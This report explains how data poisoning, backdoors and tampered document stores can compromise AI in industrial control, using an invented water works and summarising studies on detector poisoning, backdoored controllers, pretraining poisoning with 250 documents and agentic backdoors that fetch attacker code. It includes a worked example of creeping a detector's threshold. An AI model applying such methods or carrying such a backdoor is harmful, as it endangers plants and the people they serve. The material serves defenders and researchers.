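# How poisoned training data, altered document stores and tampered software get into AI-enabled industrial control systems

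## Where is AI used in industrial control, and what does it take from outside the plant?

An industrial control system consists of the computers, controllers, sensors and actuators that run a physical process, such as treating water or generating electricity. Engineers call its hardware and software operational technology (OT), to distinguish them from the information technology (IT) used in offices. An OT failure can make tanks overflow, break machines and, in the worst cases, injure people.

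Statistical software has been used in OT for many years. Language models that write control code or answer staff questions are newer, and few plant owners could build one from scratch. The model comes from one company, the software libraries from several others, and the documents from regulators and equipment makers. An attacker who can alter any of these may be able to change what the AI does inside a plant without breaking into the plant.

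### A small water works

The example here is an invented plant, a small water works that keeps a town's storage tank from running empty or overflowing. A sensor measures the depth of the water in the tank and sends the reading to a programmable logic controller (PLC), a rugged computer that reads sensors and commands pumps, valves and motors. The PLC repeatedly runs a short program that starts the pump if the depth falls below 1.5 metres and stops it if the depth passes 3.5 metres. In the control room, an operator watches the depth and the state of the pump on screens and can take over by hand. A database called the historian records the readings and the pump's starts and stops, so that engineers can look back over months or years.

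The PLC, the operator and the historian all get the depth from the same sensor. If the reading is false, the PLC acts on the wrong depth while the operator supervising it sees the same wrong value, and the historian then records it as a valid measurement.

None of this needs AI. AI is added around the control loop, and how much damage a bad model could do depends largely on how directly it can affect the pump.

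### From the pump to the office

Engineers commonly describe a plant with the Purdue model, which sorts equipment into levels by its distance from the physical process. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (December 2025) uses those levels to map where AI appears. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, together representing seven countries, wrote this guidance mostly to advise plant owners on adopting AI safely.

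Level 0 holds the devices that touch the process, such as the depth sensor and the pump in the water works. The agencies list these mainly as a source of data for training models. The PLC sits at level 1, where some modern controllers run small, pretrained models that detect abnormal readings or help keep the process in a known safe state. Level 2 consists of the control-room screens and the supervisory software behind them. Predictive models there are used to look for early signs of equipment trouble and alert the operator. Level 3 covers the whole site and includes the historian, whose long records suit models that forecast when a pump will need maintenance. Models at this level may also recommend actions to operators. Levels 4 and 5 are the business networks. The agencies place most language models there, along with AI agents, which are programs that use a model to plan and carry out tasks.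 These systems may use data that the plant has exported from OT.

Small predictive models are generally used near the equipment and language models in the office. This is only a rule of thumb, because the agencies' examples mix established uses with potential ones without counting either, and some products already work across the levels. Nuclearn (2026), a company that sells AI to nuclear plants, launched a tool in July that combines sensor trends from the historian with operator logs, procedures and maintenance records to help engineers diagnose alarms. The company says the tool is live at several plants.

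Siemens, the German automation company, has moved AI closer to the machine. According to Automation World's *Siemens Expands Automation Portfolio Toward AI-Powered, Autonomous Production*, its software can link models running on computers beside the equipment to PLCs in real time, for jobs such as controlling motion. A model linked this way helps control the machine rather than only warning people.

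### What plants are running now

Some of the best-documented uses of language models come from the nuclear power industry. Diablo Canyon, a two-reactor plant in California, announced in November 2024 that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a document assistant from the startup Atomic Canyon. The assistant uses retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), according to World Nuclear News' *AI solution deployed at Diablo Canyon*. In RAG, software fetches passages relevant to a question from a store of documents, and a language model writes an answer from them.

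The tool is meant to save staff time. In The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used at a Nuclear Power Plant*, a vice president of Pacific Gas and Electric, the plant's owner, estimated that staff spend about 15,000 hours a year searching databases, records and procedures. She described the tool as a copilot and said it does not make decisions. It runs on hardware at the site, without cloud access, so that internal documents stay there. The first users could search only public regulatory records, and the company planned to add the plant's own documents in the third quarter of 2025. The tool also writes summaries, which may be wrong. Workers can check them against the original documents, which the tool does not change, but this safeguard works only if nobody has tampered with the originals.

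Diablo Canyon was still using the software in August, when Atomic Canyon (2026) announced a second assistant, this one for the whole North American nuclear fleet. The company developed the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant (NIVA) with three industry bodies and opened it to their member plants after a six-month pilot. NIVA answers technical questions, cites its sources, and searches the industry's reports of past operating experience. A troubleshooting assistant was still in development at launch, with a pilot due later that year.

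The closest thing to a figure for uptake comes from IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese news summary of an October 2026 IEEE Spectrum report. According to the summary, vendors had offered AI tools to almost all of the 94 US reactors that year, and most had accepted. This doesn't show how heavily staff rely on the tools.

The sources of NIVA's data and models are unusually easy to trace. NIVA searches guidance from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission and technical documents from the three industry bodies, according to World Nuclear News' *Atomic Canyon launches virtual assistant for US nuclear fleet*. Its search models, called FERMI, learned nuclear vocabulary from more than 53 million pages of the commission's records, and anyone can download them from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing AI models. Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026) adds that NIVA also draws on proprietary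 material such as operating records and corrective procedures for equipment. The Diablo Canyon assistant uses FERMI too. Keeping that assistant off the cloud closes one path into it, but the models and the public records still had to come from outside the plant.

Writing control code is the other well-documented use. In April 2026 Siemens began selling the Eigen Engineering Agent, which writes PLC code, configures devices and builds control-room screens (Siemens, 2026). More than 100 companies in 19 countries had piloted it. Its potential market is the more than 600,000 users of TIA Portal, the program in which engineers set up Siemens controllers. The agent reads the customer's existing project and checks its own output, and Siemens describes the result as ready for an engineer's review. In November 2026 Siemens was still selling the agent by subscription, and its *Eigen Engineering Agent*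 product page listed a link to electrical design software, so files from that software can now shape the project too.

The agent grew out of a simpler copilot that went on sale in July 2024. Siemens supplied the copilot's automation knowledge, and a GPT model on Microsoft's cloud processed the language. Microsoft (2024) named thyssenkrupp Automation Engineering, a German machine builder, as a customer. By November 2025 Siemens was testing a version that could carry out tasks on its own. In about two years the product went from suggesting code to producing it inside the engineer's project. Plant data also leaves the site when engineers use the product. The distributor EandM assures buyers that Siemens stores no customer input in the cloud beyond the active session, which means the input is held there during the session.

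### Three AI systems for the water works

Suppose the water works buys three systems of the kinds just described. The first is an anomaly detector, a model that learns how the plant normally behaves and raises an alert when readings depart from that pattern. It should raise an alert, for example, if the pump has been running for an hour and the depth has not risen. The second is a code-writing assistant, which the works' engineer uses to revise the PLC program. The third is a document assistant, which answers the operator's questions, such as what to do when the pump overheats.

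| AI system | What it learned from | What it reads in use | Software and services from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detector | The works' own historian records, perhaps prepared by a vendor | Live depth and pump readings | Machine-learning libraries, the vendor's model file, updates |
| Code-writing assistant | Public text and code that another company collected | The works' control project, device lists, design files, example code from suppliers | A language model in the cloud, code libraries, updates |
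| Document assistant | Public text that another company collected | The works' procedures, manuals from the pump maker, guidance from regulators | A language model, a search model from a public site, updates |

The anomaly detector learns from the plant's own history, so it seems the most self-contained of the three. But that history began as sensor readings, and others may have handled the data before it reached the model. CISA and its partners advise plant owners to find out how AI vendors access their data, especially if the access is remote, in the cloud or offshore.

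The procedures, manuals and guidance form the document assistant's retrieval corpus, the collection of documents an AI assistant searches before it answers. The last column of the table lists dependencies, which are libraries, model files, services or updates from elsewhere that a system needs to run. Plant owners can acquire dependencies without deliberately choosing them. The agencies note that some OT devices now come with built-in AI, which may need an internet connection to work. An AI system's supply chain is everything needed to build, deploy and run it, from data and model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) to the channels that deliver updates.

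### Tampering with a system and deceiving it

Data poisoning means deliberately adding or changing training data so that the trained model behaves as an attacker wants. For example, poisoned historian records might train the water works' detector to treat a tank filling past 3.5 metres as normal. Poisoning can simply make a model worse at its job, or it can plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour in a model or program that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. That condition, called the trigger, can be an input, a date or a plant state. A detector with a backdoor might raise every proper alarm for months and fail to report an overfull tank only while the pump is under manual control. Someone with access to the model file or the program around it could also insert a backdoor directly.

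All of this differs from feeding a finished model a deceptive input, and the nine agencies list data poisoning and adversarial inputs as separate kinds of attack. If an attacker makes the depth sensor report 3 metres when the tank is really at 4, the effect depends on whether the detector has finished training. A trained detector is deceived, but the model itself is unchanged and works as before once the readings are accurate again. If the detector is still learning what normal looks like, the false readings become part of the model. It will then go on misjudging the tank after the sensor is accurate again, without any further action by the attacker.

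Two of the water works' systems make it hard to separate deceptive inputs from tampered components. Plants retrain their detectors as equipment ages and demand shifts, so a reading that deceives the model today can become training data next month. Siemens already sells tools for retraining models on production data at the site. Altering a page in the document assistant's retrieval corpus doesn't change the language model, which receives the page only as an input when someone asks a question. But the altered page stays in the store and can affect every later answer that draws on it, so it makes sense for the plant owner to treat it as a tampered component.

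### "Infiltration pathways"

*SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge") is a 2026 review of existing research by Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency. It sorts the ways in which large general-purpose AI changes the security of critical infrastructure into five dimensions. One dimension, "infiltration pathways", covers compromise that enters through data, models and the AI supply chain before an AI system goes into service. The review deals separately with how a failure then spreads from one plant or system to others.

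Within infiltration pathways the authors distinguish five categories:

- poisoned training data and backdoors;
- extraction of sensitive data that a model has memorised;
- weaknesses in the model supply chain, including shared libraries, retrieval corpora and update channels;
- "shadow AI", the use of AI tools that the organisation has not approved;
- copying a model by querying it many times, which helps an attacker find inputs that fool the original.

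The label fits some of these risks better than others. Poisoning and supply-chain weaknesses let harmful material into the plant, while the remaining three mostly expose valuable information. An engineer who pastes control code into a public chatbot, for example, does so while the plant is running, well after any "before deployment" stage. Grouping them still makes sense because the connections that bring models and documents into a plant can also carry its information out.

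The review is based on existing literature and includes no new experiments. The authors searched academic databases, conference proceedings, and government and industry reports, mainly from January 2015 to January 2026. They screened 250 records, kept 226, and coded each against fifty questions, ten for each dimension. They then merged the questions into 21 categories, including the five above. They assigned 65 sources to infiltration pathways and 157 to new attack and defence capabilities, and a source could count towards several dimensions.

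Thapa and colleagues state that those numbers show how much public literature covers a topic, not how often incidents happen or how much each danger matters in practice. The coding took judgement, public evidence is uneven across sectors, and they acknowledge that dimensions fixed in advance may have favoured whatever fitted them. The review is useful for seeing which routes researchers have thought to examine, but it does not estimate how likely any of them is to be used against a plant such as a water works.

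## How can false sensor data teach a plant's own models to miss an attack?

The water works has to retrain its anomaly detector as equipment ages and demand shifts, a gradual change engineers call concept drift. Without retraining, the detector would raise more and more alerts about ordinary behaviour.

Kravchik, Biggio and Shabtai (2021), in *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, point to two sets of records from the same test plant, taken at different times. The process changed so much in between that a detector trained on the older set was useless on the newer one. Retraining on recent readings fixed the problem, but it can also bring false readings into the training data.

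A plant owner can screen retraining data by using only readings that raised no alert. This keeps out a sudden, very false value, but an attacker can get past the screen by changing the readings in small steps.

### Moving the limit a little at a time

Suppose the water works also has a small holding tank whose depth stays near 50 cm. To prevent an overflow, the PLC closes the inlet if the reading reaches 80 cm. An attacker who controls the depth sensor wants to report a false 80 cm, so that the inlet closes, the tank drains and the pump below it runs dry.

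In this invented example, a simple detector has learned a mean depth of 50 cm and accepts any reading within 10 cm of it, so a sudden reading of 80 cm would raise an alert. Each retraining moves the mean halfway to the latest accepted readings. The attacker therefore starts with false readings 8 cm above the mean, which raise it to 54 cm at the next retraining, and then repeats the step from the new mean.

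| Retraining | Mean before (cm) | Highest reading accepted (cm) | False reading sent (cm) | Mean after (cm) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 60 | 58 | 54 |
| 2 | 54 | 64 | 62 | 58 |
| 3 | 58 | 68 | 66 | 62 |
| 4 | 62 | 72 | 70 | 66 |
| 5 | 66 | 76 | 74 | 70 |

After five retrainings the detector accepts anything up to 80 cm, and the false 80 cm passes without an alert.

A tighter limit slows the attacker down in two ways. If the detector accepts only readings within 5 cm of the mean, the attacker might send readings 4 cm too high, and each retraining then moves the mean by only 2 cm. The mean also has to climb to 75 cm instead of 70, and that 25 cm rise takes 13 retrainings. With weekly retraining, the attack would take three months instead of five weeks, which leaves more time for someone to check the tank with a measuring stick. But a tighter limit also causes more false alarms when the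 depth varies for harmless reasons.

Once this simple detector's mean has reached 70 cm, it raises an alert at a true reading of 50 cm, so the attacker can't go back to reporting true values. A neural network can learn several patterns of normal behaviour at once, which gives an attacker more options.

### The first experiment on industrial detectors

Kravchik and colleagues ran what they believe was the first study of poisoning against neural-network detectors that keep retraining on industrial data. Their attacker controls one sensor, which sends the same false value to the PLC and the detector, and can't tamper with the network between the PLC and the control room. Some earlier studies of deceptive inputs assumed a stronger attacker who could send different values to the PLC and the detector.

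The detector was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses a series of readings into fewer numbers and then rebuilds the readings from those numbers. After training on normal operation, it rebuilds normal readings well and unusual ones badly. The system raises an alert when the rebuilding error stays above a threshold throughout a short period.

The attacker has to solve two problems, one inside the other. The inner problem is the plant's own: training finds the model settings that best fit the data, which now include the poison. The outer problem is to choose poison that makes the resulting model rebuild the planned attack as accurately as possible. In symbols:

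$$\min_{P}\; L\big(A,\,w^{*}(P)\big)\quad\text{where}\quad w^{*}(P)=\arg\min_{w}\;L\big(T\cup P,\,w\big)$$

Here *P* is the poison, *T* the clean training data, *A* the planned attack, *w* the model's settings and *L* the reconstruction error. The poison must also not raise an alert, or it would never enter the training data, and clean readings must not raise one either.

The researchers tried two ways of creating the poisoned data. The simpler one, interpolation, takes the largest step towards the planned attack that it can without triggering an alert, retrains the detector and repeats. The other, back-gradient optimisation, runs the training calculation backwards to work out how a small change in the poisoned data would alter the trained model. If the detector began to raise alerts on clean data, the program added clean records until the alerts stopped.

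They tested both on records from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a scaled-down treatment plant at the Singapore University of Technology and Design. The records hold 51 sensor readings and equipment states per second, over seven days of normal operation and four days with 36 staged attacks. The authors picked seven attacks in which a false water level makes a tank overflow or run low. They had no access to the plant and didn't know the true levels during the attacks, so they simulated these attacks by making the same changes to normal records.

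The table gives the results for interpolation. Sequence length is the number of consecutive time steps that the detector models together. Each poison sample is a stretch of falsified signal long enough to follow the signal's usual cycle. The authors scaled the data to a range of 1, so a threshold of 0.2 is a fifth of that range.

| Simulated attack (SWaT number) | Alarm threshold | Samples at length 2 | Length 10 | Length 20 | Length 30 |
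|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level creeps up (3) | 0.1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Level jumps very high (7) | 0.2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 15 |
| Level creeps down (16) | 0.1 | 3 | failed | failed | failed |
| Level jumps low (31) | 0.1 | 11 | 31 | 29 | 39 |
| Level jumps very high (32) | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Level jumps high (33) | 0.2 | 2 | 3 | 11 | 19 |
| Level jumps very low (36) | 0.2 | 1 | 2 | 35 | 32 |

A detector that looked at only two time steps was easy to poison. Longer sequences were generally harder, because each false reading has to fit with more of the readings around it. In three of the 28 combinations, interpolation found no working poison within 300 attempts. Back-gradient optimisation failed in eight, including attack 31 at every sequence length, although it had usually done better than interpolation on smooth artificial signals.

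The threshold mattered just as it did for the holding tank. At 0.2, the two creeping attacks needed only one or two poisoned samples at any sequence length, since their false readings already looked almost normal. At 0.1, one of them was possible only for the shortest sequences. Kravchik and colleagues found that the threshold could go as low as 0.05 without causing false alarms on the SWaT records, so the detector's default of 0.2 was four times as high as it needed to be.

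Besides lowering the threshold, they examined two other defences. One was to lengthen the sequence, which reduced accuracy only slightly. The F1 score, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alerts that are correct, fell from 0.846 at length 1 to 0.824 at length 40. The other was to run two detectors with different sequence lengths side by side and let either raise the alarm. On artificial signals, one attack needed eight samples against the short-sequence detector, five against the long-sequence detector and 62 against the pair.

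These results probably overstate how easily a real attacker could succeed. The researchers assumed the attacker knew everything about the detector, including its learned settings and retraining schedule, because state-backed groups often attack industrial plants. An attacker who didn't know the schedule would have to inject the poisoned data repeatedly. The attack often needed more poisoned data than the original training set contained, which the researchers consider a form of natural resistance. They also tested the attack on recorded data. In a working plant, the PLC would act on every poisoned reading too, and might disturb the process long before the detector had been retrained to miss the real attack.

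### Making a detector worse at everything

Kravchik and colleagues wanted the detector to miss one planned attack but otherwise work normally. An attacker who doesn't care which attacks the detector misses needs far less skill.

Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, tested 11 detectors on SWaT data. In the most damaging of their three tests, they picked attack records at random and added them to the training data as examples of normal operation. The added records equalled 1% to 10% of the clean training data. They used untampered data to set the alarm thresholds and measure performance, so any loss in performance came only from the added training records.

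At 1% contamination, several of the best detectors did much worse. The F1 score of a neural network that models sequences fell from 0.88 to 0.44. Three detectors that judge a reading by its neighbours in the training data fell from around 0.85 or higher to between 0.30 and 0.40, probably because an attack looks normal to them if the training data contains a similar one. In the main training pool, 1% is about 2,800 records, or less than an hour of SWaT's second-by-second log.

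Four detectors that summarise the data more broadly held up much better, losing at most 0.07, but their scores started lower, between 0.73 and 0.81. One of them, principal component analysis, missed 31% of attack records before any tampering, compared with 20% for the sequence model. A plant owner who chose it for its resistance to poisoning would accept more missed attacks even when no data had been poisoned.

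The test may exaggerate the damage because, for most detectors, the authors split the records at random. Of two readings taken a second apart, one could land in the training set and the other in the test set. Some of the injected attack records were therefore probably near-copies of those used to test the detector. An attack of a new kind would have no such copy in the training data. However, the sequence model, which the authors tested on a later part of the attack log, also lost half its score.

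Ozbek and colleagues point out that attack records could also get into a supposedly normal archive without anyone planting them, through missing labels, misaligned event times or careless merging of historian exports. Adding random noise to clean records did little harm, but they tested only one noise level.

### Planting a trigger

To make a detector miss an attack, the attacker must know in advance what sensor readings the attack will produce. Walita, Erba and colleagues (2023), in *Blind Concealment from Reconstruction-based Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems*, argue that this is hard to find out, because rehearsing the attack on the real plant would set off the alarm and an accurate enough simulator is difficult to build. They reran the method of Kravchik and colleagues on the original models and data to see whether poisoned data made to hide one SWaT attack also hid the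 other six. It did in 26 of 42 pairings and failed completely in the other 16.

A backdoor avoids the problem, because the attacker only has to choose the trigger beforehand. Walita and colleagues used BATADAL, a set of records based on a real water distribution network with seven tanks and 11 pumps. In most of their tests, the trigger was a combination of on and off states across 12 pumps and valves. Of the 4,096 possible combinations, 4,008 never occurred in the normal records. They put one of these unused combinations into 2% to 20% of the training rows without falsifying the sensor readings. The detector learned to associate that combination with normal operation, almost regardless of what the sensors showed.

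In the most effective version, the detector's average recall (the share of attack records it flags) over 14 attacks fell from 0.58 to 0.19 when the trigger was present. The detector missed two of the attacks entirely.

The backdoor also weakened the detector when the trigger was absent. On the standard test records, accuracy fell only from 94% to 92%, but recall fell from 0.60 to 0.47. Most of those records show normal operation, so a detector can miss many more attacks while its accuracy hardly changes. A plant owner who tested recall against known attacks would have a better chance of noticing the problem.

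Using the trigger takes more access than falsifying one depth sensor. During the attack, the attacker has to change the pump and valve states that the control-room software reports to the detector. In tests that limited the attacker to the pumps and valves on a single PLC, average recall fell only to 0.52. A rule that flags pump combinations the plant has never used should catch this trigger.

*Backdoor Attacks on Fault Detection and Localization in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Jean and Kuniyilh, 2026) describes a trigger with no such obvious mark. The researchers simulated voltage faults on the IEEE 123-bus system, a standard test model of a local power grid. Their fault detector matches a snapshot of the grid's measurements with a written description of its condition, such as "no fault". A second neural network creates the trigger by making small changes to the measurements. It trains together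 with the detector and learns which changes will make the detector report that nothing is wrong.

On ordinary data, the backdoored detector was right 84% of the time, against 87% for a clean one. With the trigger present, its F1 scores on faults dropped, and they dropped further as the poisoned share of the training data rose from 10% to 40%. The authors conclude that the attack works even at 10%, but they show its success only in graphs of F1 scores and don't report how often a triggered fault passes as normal. They tested no defences. Even the clean detector was wrong about one time in eight, so the experiment is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could corrupt a detector good enough for a control room.

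### How realistic is 10%?

How an attacker could poison the training data depends on what they can access. If a grid company trains a model on a year of records, 10% of the data covers about 36 days. An attacker who controlled only a few live sensors would have to falsify their readings for five weeks without anyone noticing. Someone who could edit the historian's archive, or a vendor who prepared the training data, could change the same amount in one batch.

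The percentage may not be the hardest condition for an attacker to meet. Jean and Kuniyilh assume that the attacker can take some part in the training, or at least get feedback on the model's errors while it learns. A compromised vendor fits that assumption much better than a compromised sensor does. A vendor with that much control might find it easier to alter the finished model directly.

Shared training makes a 10% share easier to reach. In federated learning, several organisations train one model together. Each trains on its own data and sends in only the resulting changes to the model, which keeps plant records private. If ten water companies contribute equally, one compromised company supplies a tenth of the training. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026), a paper on protecting shared detectors for water systems, describes how compromised participants pass off attack traffic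 as harmless, so the shared detector learns to accept it. The same privacy prevents the other companies from inspecting the records behind those changes.

Defenders can look for changes to the model that differ sharply from other participants' changes, but attacks are being designed to avoid this check. *PoiCGAN* (2026) targets shared models that inspect factory products for defects. Earlier attacks of this kind tended to produce models that stood out from unpoisoned ones, so *PoiCGAN* generates poisoned images that make the difference less noticeable.

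### Forecasts and controllers

Anomaly detectors only warn people, but other models that learn from sensor data affect decisions more directly. Poisoning one of those models could cause harm even if the anomaly detector still worked.

Grid companies, for example, forecast the output of solar panels and other small generators, and software uses those forecasts to plan how to run the local network. In *Mind the Intention*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a backdoor for these forecasting models. When a trigger pattern appears in the recent measurements, the model produces a false forecast and the software uses it to plan.

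Chen and colleagues found that the most inaccurate forecast isn't always the most harmful. Their method identifies the hours when a mistake would hurt the network most, then builds the false forecast from real past data so that it looks plausible. In tests on three planning tasks, it disrupted operations more than earlier backdoor methods did. The attacker needs access to the forecasting model's training data and to the inputs and outputs of both the model and the planning software, but doesn't need to see inside the forecasting model. Chen and colleagues also criticise an earlier attack on simpler forecasting models for poisoning half of the training samples, which would be hard to hide.

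Engineers can also derive a controller from data by running a machine, recording how it responds to commands, and calculating a feedback rule from the recording. In *Anomaly Score Preserving Data Poisoning Attacks on Data-Driven Controller Design*, Tsuboi, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) showed how false readings during the recording can produce a dangerous rule yet pass a standard data check.

The check tests whether any plausible machine could have produced the data. Suppose the true readings *x* follow the rule *x*ₜ₊₁ = *Ax*ₜ + *Bu*ₜ, where *u* is the command and *A* and *B* describe the machine. The attacker multiplies every set of readings by the same invertible matrix *T*. The false readings then follow a rule of the same form, with *TAT*⁻¹ in place of *A* and *TB* in place of *B*, so they consistently describe a different machine from the one the controller will run. If the attacker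 chooses a suitable *T*, the false readings get the same anomaly score as the true ones.

This attack was tested on a simulated suspension system. Stability was measured by the spectral radius, which is below 1 when disturbances die away and above 1 when they grow. A controller designed from clean data gave 0.924. One designed from the poisoned data gave 2.674, which is highly unstable, yet the anomaly score was almost zero. Random noise of roughly similar size left the system stable but raised the anomaly score to about 60,000.

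This attacker knows the machine completely and can alter every measurement of its state. The engineers know nothing about the machine beforehand, whereas real engineers could often rule out some of the false machines. The simulated data contained no noise, and the changes to it were large enough to see on a graph. When Tsuboi and colleagues made the changes about 60% smaller, the resulting controller remained stable. *Data Poisoning Attacks Can Systematically Destabilize Data-Driven Control Synthesis* (2026) drops the assumption that the attacker knows exactly how the engineers will calculate the controller.

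In *BADControl*, Burbano, Sasahara and colleagues (2026) poisoned the data used to tune two common types of controller, including proportional-integral-derivative (PID) control, which is widespread in industry. The resulting controller behaves normally until it meets an oscillation at one particular frequency, which it amplifies. It therefore passes a first trial that an unstable controller would probably fail.

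They tested it mainly on simulated cars that keep their distance from the vehicle in front. When an attacker's car ahead sped up and slowed down at the chosen frequency, the backdoored car crashed in every run with strong acceleration. With gentler acceleration, it crashed in 33% or 78% of runs, depending on the controller. Cars with clean controllers never crashed. The attack also worked on small robots in a laboratory. An automated tool that searches for dangerous manoeuvres found one crash in 30 runs with the PID controller and none in 30 with the other controller.

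Burbano and colleagues say the method extends to industrial automation, though they didn't test it there. An outsider can drive in front of a car but usually can't shake a water tank inside a closed plant, so an attacker there would probably have to create the oscillation by falsifying a sensor. The attacker would need access when the engineers tune the controller and again later.

Clean plant data may not prevent a backdoor either. Some developers now build controllers on a pretrained world model, a learned simulator that predicts how a system will respond to actions. In *When the World Lies*, Riaño, Abad and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in such a model, then trained controllers on it using only clean data. In the strongest cases, the trigger steered the controller's action towards the attacker's target at every step where the trigger appeared.

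## How can poisoned text and code corrupt the language models engineers use?

Unlike the anomaly detector, the water works' code-writing assistant learned nearly everything from text and code written by strangers, and nobody at the works could read it all. If an attacker adds suitable examples to that material, the assistant might write a harmful pump program when an engineer asks for one.

### From the open web to a pump program

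Developers train such an assistant in stages. In the first stage, called pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection, most of it copied from the web. Anyone who can publish a web page, edit an online encyclopedia or leave a comment can try to get text into that collection.

Fine-tuning continues the training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, which teach the model to follow instructions, refuse dangerous requests or write a particular kind of code. Outsiders have less chance to interfere because developers usually choose the examples privately. But developers often get them from contractors, whom an attacker could infiltrate, as Souly, Rando and colleagues point out in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025).

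A model may then be fine-tuned further to learn PLC code, sometimes by a company that had no part in the earlier stages. *MetaIndux-PLC*, for example, describes a model fine-tuned in repeated rounds to write motion-control programs. In *Training LLMs for Generating IEC 61131-3 Structured Text with Online Feedback* (2024), the model generates new training examples in Structured Text, one of the PLC programming languages defined by the international standard IEC 61131-3. A compiler checks their syntax, and a second language model assesses whether they do what they should. Anyone who tampered with the second model could influence what the first one learns.

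Files planted in the customer's project or among its stored example code can also mislead the finished assistant, without changing the model.

### Getting text into the training data

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in 2023 that outsiders could cheaply alter well-known training collections. Some collections list web addresses instead of storing copies of the pages. If the owner of a listed address lets it lapse, an attacker can buy it, and everyone who downloads the collection afterwards gets the attacker's content. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) reports their estimate that poisoning 0.01% of LAION-400M, a list of images and captions, would cost about $60. They also estimated that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text. According to Souly and colleagues, that would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a public collection for pretraining language models.

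Wikipedia is a small part of newer training collections, so Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, studied how attackers could poison training data through comment sections on ordinary websites. To avoid harming real sites, they replaced the comments in saved copies of web pages with test text, then ran the pages through the kind of software that developers use to prepare training data.

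They found comment sections on 3.4% of 181,857 pages. The test text survived the conversion from web page to plain text 71.9% of the time, and 5.5% of the pages that got that far also passed the filters for language and quality. Multiplying the three figures gives

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013,$$

or about 0.13% of all pages. An attacker who wanted 250 poisoned pages in the final collection would therefore have to try roughly 190,000. Graf and colleagues consider this feasible with automated commenting software. Moderators would presumably delete some of the comments before anyone copied the page, which would push the number up.

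Some developers have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. In tests by Graf and colleagues, rewriting removed the strange strings of characters planted to make a model produce nonsense, but about two-thirds of the false claims planted in ordinary prose survived.

### Why 250 documents can be enough

Earlier experiments usually assumed that an attacker must poison a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more text, so under that assumption the attacker would need to poison more documents as models grew, and the attack would become impractical.

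Souly and colleagues, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities, tested this assumption by pretraining 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data. Each document began with ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and then gibberish. A successfully poisoned model would write normally until the phrase appeared, then produce gibberish.

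The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, although the largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of 50 as noticeable damage, and the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200.

A poisoned document averaged 1,680 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes, so 250 documents came to 420,000 tokens. The researchers' standard amount of training text was 20 tokens per parameter. The table compares the 250 documents with what an attacker would need if poisoning required 0.1% of the training text.

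| Model size (parameters) | Training text (tokens) | Documents needed for a 0.1% share | Share that 250 documents make up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 7,100 | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 24,000 | 0.0011% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 83,000 | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 155,000 | 0.00016% |

If poisoning required a fixed share of the training data, an attacker would need about 22 times as many documents for the largest model as for the smallest. With a fixed number of documents, the attacker's work stays the same as the training data grows, and there are more web pages where they could plant the poison.

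But the planted behaviour was very simple. If the water works' assistant answered a request for pump code with gibberish, the engineer would notice at once and the pump would not be harmed. The researchers chose this behaviour partly because they could measure it straight after pretraining. They didn't test whether it would survive the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, and in a related experiment further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor. Anthropic, the AI company that took part in the study, says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models or for more complex behaviour such as writing backdoored code. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any chosen text into the training data, because someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could add more poisoned text by making that page longer.

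Souly and colleagues also tested a more harmful attack, poisoning fine-tuning data so that Llama 3.1 8B, a model anyone can download, would refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger was present. Increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. The same was true of GPT-3.5 Turbo, fine-tuned through OpenAI's public service. A company that customises a closed model with its own examples can therefore poison it by accident if it hasn't checked where those examples came from.

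### From gibberish to harmful commands

In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) pretrained models on 100 billion tokens of web text with a little poison mixed in, then used clean data to turn them into agents that run commands on a computer. The poison was meant to make the agent download and run a program from the attacker's server when a trigger appeared. Because the attacker could change that program at any time, one memorised command would give them lasting control over the victim's machine.

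The researchers poisoned the training data with either sample conversations in which an assistant gave the harmful command or ordinary-looking documents, such as technical notes, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. The documents worked much better. When poison made up 0.1% of the training text, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, gave the command for 92.7% of triggered requests if it was trained on the documents and 3.2% if it was trained on the conversations.

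In those figures, the attacker succeeds on a request if any of 32 attempts produces the command. With a single attempt, the 92.7% success rate falls to 50.9%. The researchers argue that the higher figure is fairer because an agent in use meets the trigger many times. The lower figure seems more relevant for an assistant that writes one pump program and then goes unused for months.

The trigger in these tests was any file path containing a particular company's name. A user at that company could supply it through normal work, and it worked on paths the model had never seen in training. When the trigger was instead a rare string of symbols, which an attacker would have to plant where the agent would read it, success over 32 attempts was only 10.5%. Without a trigger, the poisoned models almost never gave the command, and they scored about as well on ordinary tests as clean models.

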